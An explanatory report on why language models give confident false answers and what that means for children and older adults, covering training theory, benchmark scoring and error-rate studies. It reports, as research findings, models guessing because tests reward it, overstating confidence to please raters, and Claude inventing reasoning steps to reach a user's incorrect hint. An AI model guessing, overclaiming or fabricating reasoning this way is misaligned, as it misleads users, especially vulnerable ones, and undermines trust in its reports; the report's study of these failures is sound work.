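# Unreliable answers from language models and their effect on children and older adults

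## What language models do and who counts as a vulnerable user

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then turn it into a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or build it into a search engine. It answers quickly and fluently, but some of its answers are false. A false answer can mislead anyone, but much of the public worry is about children and older adults, who are assumed to be easier to mislead or to have more to lose.

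People in both groups see such answers even if they never open a chatbot. Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 2 billion users. Children can also use chatbots directly, and in Scientific American's *Kids See a Lot More Misinformation Than We Think*, the cognitive scientist Evan Orticio describes Gemini as the first major AI platform to admit users under 13.

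### How a chatbot produces an answer

Halvorin is an invented cough medicine. The correct gap between adult doses, printed on its leaflet, is eight hours. A user types, "How long should I wait between doses of Halvorin?"

The model computes the probability that each piece of text in its vocabulary comes next. "You" gets a high probability, so the software picks it, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. "Should" follows, then "wait", then "at least". The next piece has to be a number. The training text contained thousands of sentences about cough medicines and perhaps one about Halvorin, so the model might give "four" a probability of 50%, "six" 30% and "eight" 15%. The software draws one of these, usually the most likely one, and the user reads, "You should wait at least four hours between doses." Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, but they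 produce it in the same way, piece by piece.

This procedure included no check against the leaflet, and the sentence would have been equally good English with "eight" in it.

The probabilities come from *pretraining*. The model predicts each next word in a huge corpus of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that came next a little more probable. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the corpus has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so large models hardly ever get them wrong. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date was not in the corpus, the model can only guess. (A mathematical form of this argument gives a lower bound on the error rate.) Fluency comes from patterns that recur in nearly every document, while the truth of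 a particular detail may depend on one document or on none. A model can therefore write almost perfectly while guessing at the details, so a well-written sentence is no evidence that its content is right.

Pretraining alone does not make an assistant. Given the Halvorin question, a pretrained model might continue the text as a forum thread, adding a second poster who complains about the taste. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on example conversations, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and on tasks whose results a program can check. The model then answers the question in a polite, helpful tone. Post-training also removes many false statements, but those that remain appear in the same tone as the rest of the model's answers.

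In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that a DeepSeek model, told to give the first author's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A person who asked only once would not see the disagreement that shows the model was guessing.

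Most people ask a question only once and judge the answer by what they see. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, concludes that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy. This may be a reasonable rule with a human speaker, since someone who replies at once and in detail often knows the subject.

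### What web search adds

Many chatbots can now search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's input. The model then predicts its answer from that text as well as from its training. When the input includes the Halvorin leaflet, "eight" becomes by far the most probable number.

Web search comes close to solving the problem for short questions whose answers are somewhere on the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of GPT-5 with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and that about 3% of the test's items are probably faulty. The paper therefore introduces a harder test of 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with follow-up questions and an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. The best system tested,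 Claude Opus 4.5, got about 60% of its checkable claims wrong or unsupported without search and about 30% with it. Newer models have since replaced it, so these percentages are dated. The type of error that remained was citing a real source, correctly named, for a detail that the source does not contain. In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

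Google's summaries show the same weakness. Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews on trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 separate claims. They found no support on the cited pages for 11.0% of the claims. In about a third of those cases the page conflicted with the claim, and in the rest the text they could retrieve did not address it. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues found much less support for answers to health questions. They put 3,611 such questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. The two teams used different automated checkers and very different questions, with the health questions averaging 44 words, far longer than a typical search. The gap between their results is therefore only weak evidence that the health topic itself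 makes the summaries less reliable.

An unsupported statement may still be true, but the reader has no source to check it against. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview matched its sources and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. In one of their questions, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Overviews on high-risk questions were also more likely to lack sources altogether, with 17.6% citing none, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

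So a chatbot with search could still give a wrong answer about Halvorin. It might find the page for the children's syrup and report that interval, or give the right interval but wrongly cite the leaflet as saying that the user can drink alcohol.

### The terms, applied to one answer

If the chatbot answers "four hours", that is a *hallucination*, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Studies use the term differently, which affects the numbers they report. Fan and colleagues count any claim that its cited source doesn't support, so they would also count a correct "eight hours" with an invented citation.

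The chatbot could instead have answered "I don't know", or asked whether the user has the adult medicine or the children's syrup. Either reply is an *abstention*. OpenAI sorts replies to questions with one right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. The distinction matters because a system can make fewer errors by abstaining more often, without answering more questions correctly.

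*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with a weather forecast: when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. A single answer given with 70% confidence cannot show whether a model is calibrated. Testing that requires collecting all the answers the model gave at 70% confidence and checking whether about 70% of them were right. Chatbots usually show users the answer without its probability.

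Other terms describe the person. *Over-reliance* means accepting an answer that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting one that is right. Passi and colleagues set the possibilities out in a grid, which for Halvorin looks like this:

| | The user follows the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers "eight hours" (right) | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
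| The chatbot answers "four hours" (wrong) | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which an observer cannot see directly. A man who says in a survey that he distrusts chatbots still relies on one if he takes a second dose of medicine after four hours because the chatbot gave that interval.

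*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. A person whose trust is well calibrated can still over-rely on a particular answer, because trust calibration describes a habit and over-reliance describes a single acceptance. Passi and colleagues borrow an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the system on the rare occasion when it is wrong, they have over-relied by the grid above, though following it was a sensible policy. For Halvorin, good trust calibration might mean trusting a chatbot about common painkillers but reading the leaflet for a medicine that few people have written about.

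This report also uses two measures from psychology. *Selective trust* is a preference for sources that have been accurate before, and it is a standard measure in research with children. A child shows it by asking somebody else after catching the chatbot in an error about Halvorin. *Discernment* is the ability to rate true claims as more credible than false ones. A person who disbelieves both "four hours" and "eight hours" never over-relies but has no discernment, so low over-reliance alone is not evidence of good judgment.

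### Three ways of being vulnerable

A *vulnerable user* is a person who is more likely to believe a wrong answer, less able to check it, or more harmed by acting on it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of how to evaluate models for real users, found a consistent safety gap for high-vulnerability users across models and subject areas, which means that the safety of advice depends partly on who asked for it. Belief, checking and harm have different causes, though people tend to treat them as one problem. Belief depends on what a person already knows and has seen the system do. Checking depends on reading, expertise and access to another source; Passi and colleagues note that experts may be able to verify an answer where novices need help. Harm depends on the question and on the person's circumstances. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity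 limit for a lift.

The same false answer, "four hours", shows how these can vary. The people below are illustrations, not findings.

A six-year-old who hears a smart speaker give a false answer about taking an extra dose of medicine may well believe it, particularly if she has never heard the speaker be wrong. She cannot read the leaflet. An extra dose would be more dangerous for her than for an adult because she is small, but her father keeps the bottle on a high shelf, and in most homes the false answer would not lead to a child taking the medicine.

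A fifteen-year-old who has seen a chatbot get his chemistry homework wrong may trust its answers less than his parents do. He can read a medicine's leaflet and find a pharmacy's website in a minute. But he also takes medicine unsupervised, so if he does not check the chatbot's answer, no adult would catch a mistake before he takes a dose.

An eighty-year-old retired pharmacist sees at once that four hours looks short for this kind of drug, and she knows where to check. If she followed the answer, she might be harmed more than either of the others, because she takes four other medicines and her kidneys clear drugs slowly. Her neighbour, who is the same age and has early dementia, faces the same medical risk but would not notice the problem or know where to check.

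Children, like older adults, are a varied group. Orticio writes in Scientific American that by about age three or four, children can pick out informants who are accurate and informed. Four-year-olds who have noticed errors on a platform look for more evidence before accepting a new claim from it, while children who have seen no errors there do almost no checking. Reasoning about a source's motives, such as an advertiser's, can remain difficult through the tween years. A child may therefore be able to judge accuracy years before judging motives, and two children of the same age may differ because only one has noticed a language model's errors.

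*Feeling Machines* (2025), a discussion of emotional AI, describes vulnerability as "not a fixed category". *ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists fatigue, grief, illness and money worries among the things that can temporarily weaken an adult's judgment. A forty-year-old with a fever, reading a dosage at three in the morning, is vulnerable in this way. *ComBodied Agents* also warns against protection that becomes paternalism. A rule that assumed everyone over 75 was as vulnerable as the neighbour would be paternalistic toward the pharmacist.

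People who see more machine-written answers will see more false ones, even if they are no more gullible than anyone else. Xu and colleagues found that searches worded as questions brought up an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches, and they suggest that less experienced searchers may therefore see more machine-written answers.

Wrong answers may mislead children and older adults more often than they mislead other adults, or they may mislead everyone about equally but do these groups more harm. The remedy depends on which is true. If these groups are more easily misled, it might help to make a chatbot's uncertainty visible or to teach people to check its answers. If the difference is in the harm, the priority is to reduce errors about medicines and money for all users. Telling the two apart requires comparing how people of different ages judge the same right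 and wrong answers. A report of one injured child is not enough, because nobody knows how many adults received the same answer, believed it and came to no harm. Research on older adults is especially scarce. *GrandGuard* (2026), which sorts the risks that chatbots pose to them into 50 types, describes the existing research as limited and mostly concerned with whether the systems are useful to older people, rather than safe.

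## Why predicting the next word produces confident errors

The Halvorin model gave "four" a probability of only 50%, yet wrote a complete sentence with no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues offer the most developed explanation of why training produces this behavior. They released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

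They argue that pretraining would make a model guess at some facts even if its training text contained no false statements. They add that post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about those facts, but that the tests developers use to compare models give more points for guessing.

### Sorting true statements from false ones

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier to analyze than writing. In this task, which they call the "Is it valid?" problem, plausible statements must be sorted into valid statements and errors. Half of the statements are true and drawn from the kind of text used for training, and the other half are false and picked at random.

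Any language model can sort the cards, because it assigns a probability to every text. Somebody only has to choose a cut-off, then count every statement above it as valid and every statement below it as an error. The paper sets the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. If a model sorts the cards badly, and it also imitates the full range of its training text, then some of what it writes must be false. Theorem 1 states how much:

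error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The *error rate* is the probability that a text generated by the model is false.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share of cards that the model sorts wrongly.
- *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* is the set of erroneous ones. The bars mean "the number of", so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
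- *δ* (delta) is the calibration term. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. δ is the gap between how often the model generates one of them and how often one occurs in the kind of text used for training.

Suppose a village has 100 people, and the only possible statements have the form "Mia's birthday is 4 January", with one statement for each person and each of 365 days. Of these 36,500 statements, 100 are true and 36,400 are false. The villagers mention each true birthday equally often. A model is trained on a sample of their statements that happens to leave out the birthdays of 40 people. It learns the other 60 birthdays perfectly. It has no information about the missing 40, so for each of those people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days.

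The cut-off is 1/36,400. The model gives each of the 60 learned birthdays a probability of 1/100, far above the cut-off, and each statement about the other 40 people a probability of 1/36,500, just below it. It therefore sorts all the statements about those 40 people as errors, including the 40 that are true. It sorts every false card correctly and 40% of the true cards incorrectly. True cards make up half the pile, so the misclassification rate is 20%.

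The ratio |V|/|E| is 100/36,400, or about 0.3%. δ is zero because the 60 learned statements make up 60% of both what the model generates and what the villagers say. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 20% − 0.3% − 0, or 39.7%. The 20% is doubled because true cards are only half the pile, so failing to recognize a true statement counts half as much in the sorting task as in the model's own writing. The model's actual error rate is 39.9%, since it generates a statement about an unknown villager 40% of the time and gets the day right once in 365 attempts.

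The model could avoid these errors by generating statements only about the 60 people whose birthdays it learned. Those statements would then make up 100% of its output, although they make up only 60% of what the villagers say. δ would rise to 40%, and the minimum would fall below zero. So the theorem allows a model to never be wrong, but only if it departs from the text it imitates.

Pretraining discourages such a departure. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If a model gave the other 40 birthdays no probability at all, its penalty would be infinite the first time one of them came up. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that whenever δ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by some single factor would lower the average penalty. A well-trained model should therefore have a small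 δ.

The theorem uses a narrower kind of calibration than a match between stated confidence and accuracy. The model that talks only about 60 villagers is badly calibrated in this sense, yet its stated confidence could match its accuracy perfectly.

### Three reasons for sorting badly

The theorem is useful because statisticians already know a lot about why sorting goes wrong. Sometimes a pattern exists but the model represents it poorly. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes it hard for them to count letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, though the right answer is one. A clearer example is an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. When it reaches "completely out of", it cannot tell whether the sentence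 began with "she" or "he". If the two are equally common, it will get "his mind" or "her mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could represent, so a better model would not help with the 40 missing villagers. Real training text also contains false statements, which a model can repeat. By design, the theorem does not account for these, so actual error rates may be higher than its minimum.

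### Facts that appear only once

The village example assumes that somebody knows how many birthdays the training text left out. Nobody can count the missing facts in a real corpus directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many there are.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Seeing many species only once suggests that there are many more she hasn't seen. Likewise, if many facts appear exactly once in a corpus, many similar facts probably don't appear in it at all.

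Kalai and Vempala used this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the *Nature* paper extends it to models that answer questions and can abstain. Its result applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. A pretrained model's error rate on these facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

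The "about" covers three corrections, which the full theorem subtracts from the share of one-time facts:

error rate ≥ share of one-time facts − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so the first correction is about 0.5 percentage points. With a billion training examples, the second correction is also about 0.5 points, and the minimum error rate is 19% if δ is zero. With only a million examples, the second correction is almost 12 points and the minimum is about 8%. The result is therefore most informative for models trained on a great deal of text.

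The errors in the theorem come from facts the model has never seen. The facts it has seen once serve only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. Models may get one-time facts wrong in practice, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, allows the model to memorize everything it has seen, even once. An answer that was not in the text cannot have influenced training, so the proof treats it as if somebody had drawn it at random after training ended. No method of training could do better than chance on such a question.

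The supplement also describes a learner that does nearly as well as the theorem allows. It repeats answers it has seen. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would therefore not solve the problem. If a third of the responses to a certain question in the corpus are "I don't know", a calibrated model will give that response a third of the time and guess the rest of the time.

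Country capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the corpus, so the share of facts that appear only once is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Albert Einstein's birthday also appears in many places, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues give town meeting notes as another likely source of facts that appear only once.

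References to books and articles fit the theorem less well, because invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though authors, libraries and journals repeat real titles many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, compared with a database. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they show that models can get even frequently repeated information wrong.

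Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between one-time facts and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-time facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the share of one-time facts because the models also became less calibrated, which the theorem allows.

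They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. They deliberately made one model too confident about 5% of its training examples by repeating them ten times near the end of training, and its hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving but did not fall. Two other models hallucinated more when the repetition came at the end of training, and 8–10% less when it came at the start.

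These experiments support the theory's claim that one-time facts and calibration both affect the error rate. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the text was artificial. The journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, so the test was less independent than it might look.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers have many ways to reduce errors after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models makes these methods less effective.

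Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it names a day and no chance if it abstains. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

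Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of answers right and 75% wrong on SimpleQA, while a later model ranked lower on accuracy, with 22% right, but got only 26% wrong because it abstained on the rest.

Some school exams deal with this problem by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with confidence c in its answer can expect to score c − (1 − c) × L if it gives that answer. This is more than 0 only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). For an answer with 60% confidence, the best choice changes as the penalty rises:

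| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed, L/(1 + L) | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Say "I don't know" |

The Halvorin model's most probable answer had a probability of 50%, so the model should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1. For a question about medicine, the right penalty might be much higher than 3. With a penalty of 99, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. No single penalty suits every question, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust.

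"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. A model could therefore score higher by partly inventing an answer than by saying it doesn't know.

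This part of the argument is less certain than the theorems. The proof shows how a model should answer to get the highest score, but not how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots exists because developers chased those scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations contribute indirectly, because developers use test results to choose data, methods and finished models, so a technique that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy is less likely to reach users. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. A company can also choose fewer errors over a higher ranking, as the later OpenAI model's many abstentions suggest.

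### What happens inside a model when a name seems familiar

The theory treats a model as a list of probabilities and leaves out how the network computes them. Interpretability researchers study that computation by looking for *features*, patterns of activity in the network that correspond to concepts. They strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default, which the researchers had not expected. When a user asks a question, a group of features that lead to a "can't answer" reply is active by default. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and things suppressed this group, and the model gave an answer. The group stayed active when the question was about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar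 name, and the model declined.

The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The same failure can happen without any interference. When the model recognizes a person's name but has no other information about them, the familiar name is sometimes enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. A heavily advertised medicine with an obscure dosing schedule might cause this kind of error, because the name would be familiar from thousands of pages but the schedule might be on only one leaflet.

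Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals for known and unknown athletes, films and other entities in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They identified the signals in a model that had only been pretrained, then showed that the same signals affected whether the chat version refused to answer. Post-training seems to have made use of an existing ability to recognize names.

These findings help explain why a model can decline to answer some questions but invent answers to others that look equally hard. Post-training adds a check that responds partly to whether the subject is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact. The evidence is still narrow. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old.

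### What human raters prefer

Post-training also shapes the tone of an answer. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, the chatbot learns to leave them out.

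*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found this pattern in reward-model scores. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added words of certainty 0.82, and statements with words of doubt −1.86. The chatbot's advice to wait at least four hours was a plain statement, the style that scored highest. Human raters similarly marked down answers that hedged, though they did not particularly favor "I'm certain that". Models trained on human feedback also used more words of certainty than of doubt, while models without that training did the opposite.

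*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reached a compatible result by studying answers that stated a level of confidence. All the reward models it tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, to varying degrees. Models trained on human feedback also overstated their confidence on all five sets of questions. Both works show how this training method can go wrong, but they date from 2024 and may not describe the newest chatbots.

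*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate. It bases this claim on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own. The argument is plausible because raters can see whether an answer is hedged, but may not notice that it is wrong unless they look up the facts. Someone who has never heard of Halvorin would probably prefer "at least four hours" to "I'm not sure, check the leaflet".

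Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, though the evidence here is thinner. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard math problem with an incorrect hint, the model sometimes worked backward from the hint, inventing steps that led to the user's answer. This shows that a model can build an argument to fit a user's belief, but not that human ratings cause it to do so. If the behavior extends to ordinary questions, a person who asks "It's four hours, isn't it?" could get a worse answer than one who asks how long to wait.

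Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The method can reduce a model's errors while making the remaining ones harder to spot.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made in some news reports, that the theorems mean chatbots will always make things up. Their minimum applies to calibrated pretrained models, and a finished chatbot need not be calibrated. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. In a talk about the paper, Vempala says post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. He also points to GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and became less so after post-training, as its hallucinations declined.

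Deciding when to abstain may be easier than finding the correct answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue the opposite in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Their proof treats a language model as a computer program that turns each question into an answer, and it assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer. They then use a technique called diagonalization, which starts by numbering all current language models and all possible questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

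The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to each question is defined to differ from the answers of every model up to that number on the list. The correct answer to question 100, for example, differs from the answers of all the first 100 models. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many questions. More training does not help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training.

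The proof is sound, but it has limited bearing on ordinary use. Its "correct answers" are constructed only to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that questions about medicines or birthdays work that way. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the result and prove a slightly stronger version. They then show that the probability of an error can still be as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a low probability of error, because those questions may have almost no chance of coming up. For example, nobody will ever type a question longer than a billion words, although there are infinitely many such questions.

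Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm. A practical weakness of their result is that it assumes nothing about patterns in language, so "enough" data could mean far more than anybody has. The data falls short for facts that appear in it once or never.

The main disagreement is whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli say it does unless it is the one correct output, so a model cannot avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues consider it a valid reply. The second definition is better for judging harm to users, because a person who reads "I don't know" about Halvorin will probably look for the leaflet, while a person who reads "four hours" may take the next dose too soon.

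Abstaining has a drawback even under the second definition. Kalai and colleagues cite work proving that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers could make a chatbot that almost never hallucinates if people would accept it declining many more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. Web search lessens this drawback by supplying missing facts, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still favors a guess.

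### What this predicts for children's and older adults' questions

The theory classifies questions by how often their answers appear in writing, not by the age of the person asking. None of the works above compared questions from people of different ages, so what follows is an inference from the theory.

Language models should answer many of children's school questions fairly reliably, because thousands of pages give the capital of France, the order of the planets and the date of a famous battle. Errors should be more common when a child asks about the history of their own village or a minor character in a little-read book. Errors should also be common when the question is about the child's own life, such as the date of the school sports day. The correct response to many of these personal questions is to ask for more information.

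An older adult might ask about the opening hours of a small clinic, a bus route, a local pension office or a former neighbor whose only mention in print is an obituary. Such facts tend to appear once or not at all. A question about medicines can also be obscure, even when each medicine is well documented on its own. The retired pharmacist in the earlier example takes four other medicines, so adding Halvorin would create ten possible pairs among the five. Few documents might discuss some of those pairs, and perhaps none discusses all five medicines together.

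Recent facts are a problem for everyone. If a benefit rule changed last month, the training text may contain many copies of the old rule and none of the new one. The model then has a well-supported answer that is out of date. The theorem on one-time facts doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that questions resemble the training text. Search should help if an official page explains the new rule, but it should help less with local or personal facts that nobody has put online.

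A forty-year-old who asked any of these questions would get the same unreliable answers. The theory is no reason to think that children or older adults are easier to mislead. If they ask about obscure, local, personal or recent matters more often than other people, they will receive more false answers, even if they judge each answer as well as others do. Testing whether they ask such questions more often would require collecting a large sample of real questions from people of different ages and checking how often the answers appear in training text.

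## How often chatbots are wrong, and for whom

The theory gives a minimum error rate for pretrained models, but it doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will be wrong. Researchers measure that by asking chatbots questions and checking the answers. The error rates they find range from 4% to more than 90%, largely because the tests differ greatly in difficulty and count different things as errors.

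### Counting guesses and abstentions separately

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law, business and software engineering. It measures what models know without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives each model three scores:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
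- The *hallucination rate* is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.
- The *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it does not answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. Of the 32% of questions it does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to 70%, or about 22% of all questions, and abstains on the rest, about 10% of all questions.

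The table compares this model with another invented one that knows less but also guesses less. For simplicity, neither gives partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% | 46 |
| Model B | 50% | 5% | 45% | 10% | 45 |

The net scores are almost equal, but model A gives more than four times as many wrong answers as model B. When model A answers, it is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 9% for model B. Model B would be safer for people who believe answers without checking them, though someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer model A.

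Real models differ in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October update, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has both the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67). The difference between the two means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right, and this share is its hallucination rate.

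Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, a third of Fable's share. But they also gave fewer right answers than Fable. Their accuracy cannot be much above 66%, or their net scores would have been among the top three, which all belong to Fable. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, a model from 2025, has 3 trillion. A small model can store far fewer facts, but it can still learn to decline questions it can't answer.

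Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero. But the scoring still leaves room for a good deal of guessing. A wrong answer subtracts one point, so by the calculation in the previous section, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

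These percentages don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong, because test designers look for questions that are hard for models. For example, Alansari and Luqman (2026, *HalluScore*) built an Arabic test of 827 questions. They tried many of the candidate questions on several models and kept those most likely to produce hallucinations. Such a test is good for comparing models, but a poor guide to how often they are wrong in everyday use.

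### Longer conversations

Most tests consist of single questions, while people often ask a chatbot several in a row. In HalluHard, the test of questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, Fan and colleagues used another language model to play the user. It read each answer and wrote a natural follow-up question until the conversation contained three answers. An automated judge then took up to five factual claims from each answer, opened the cited sources and checked whether they supported the claims. For programming, it instead checked each whole answer for commands and functions that don't exist.

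On medical guidelines, the judge rejected 85.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims when the model had no web search and 29.2% when it did. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the rate fell from 74.0% without search to 48.8% with it. On legal questions, however, the judge rejected slightly more of the same GPT model's claims with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

These figures are much higher than the share of false statements would be, because they include true claims with bad citations, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The questions were also more like those on a written medical exam than those a patient would ask. One called for a discussion of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of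 the time.

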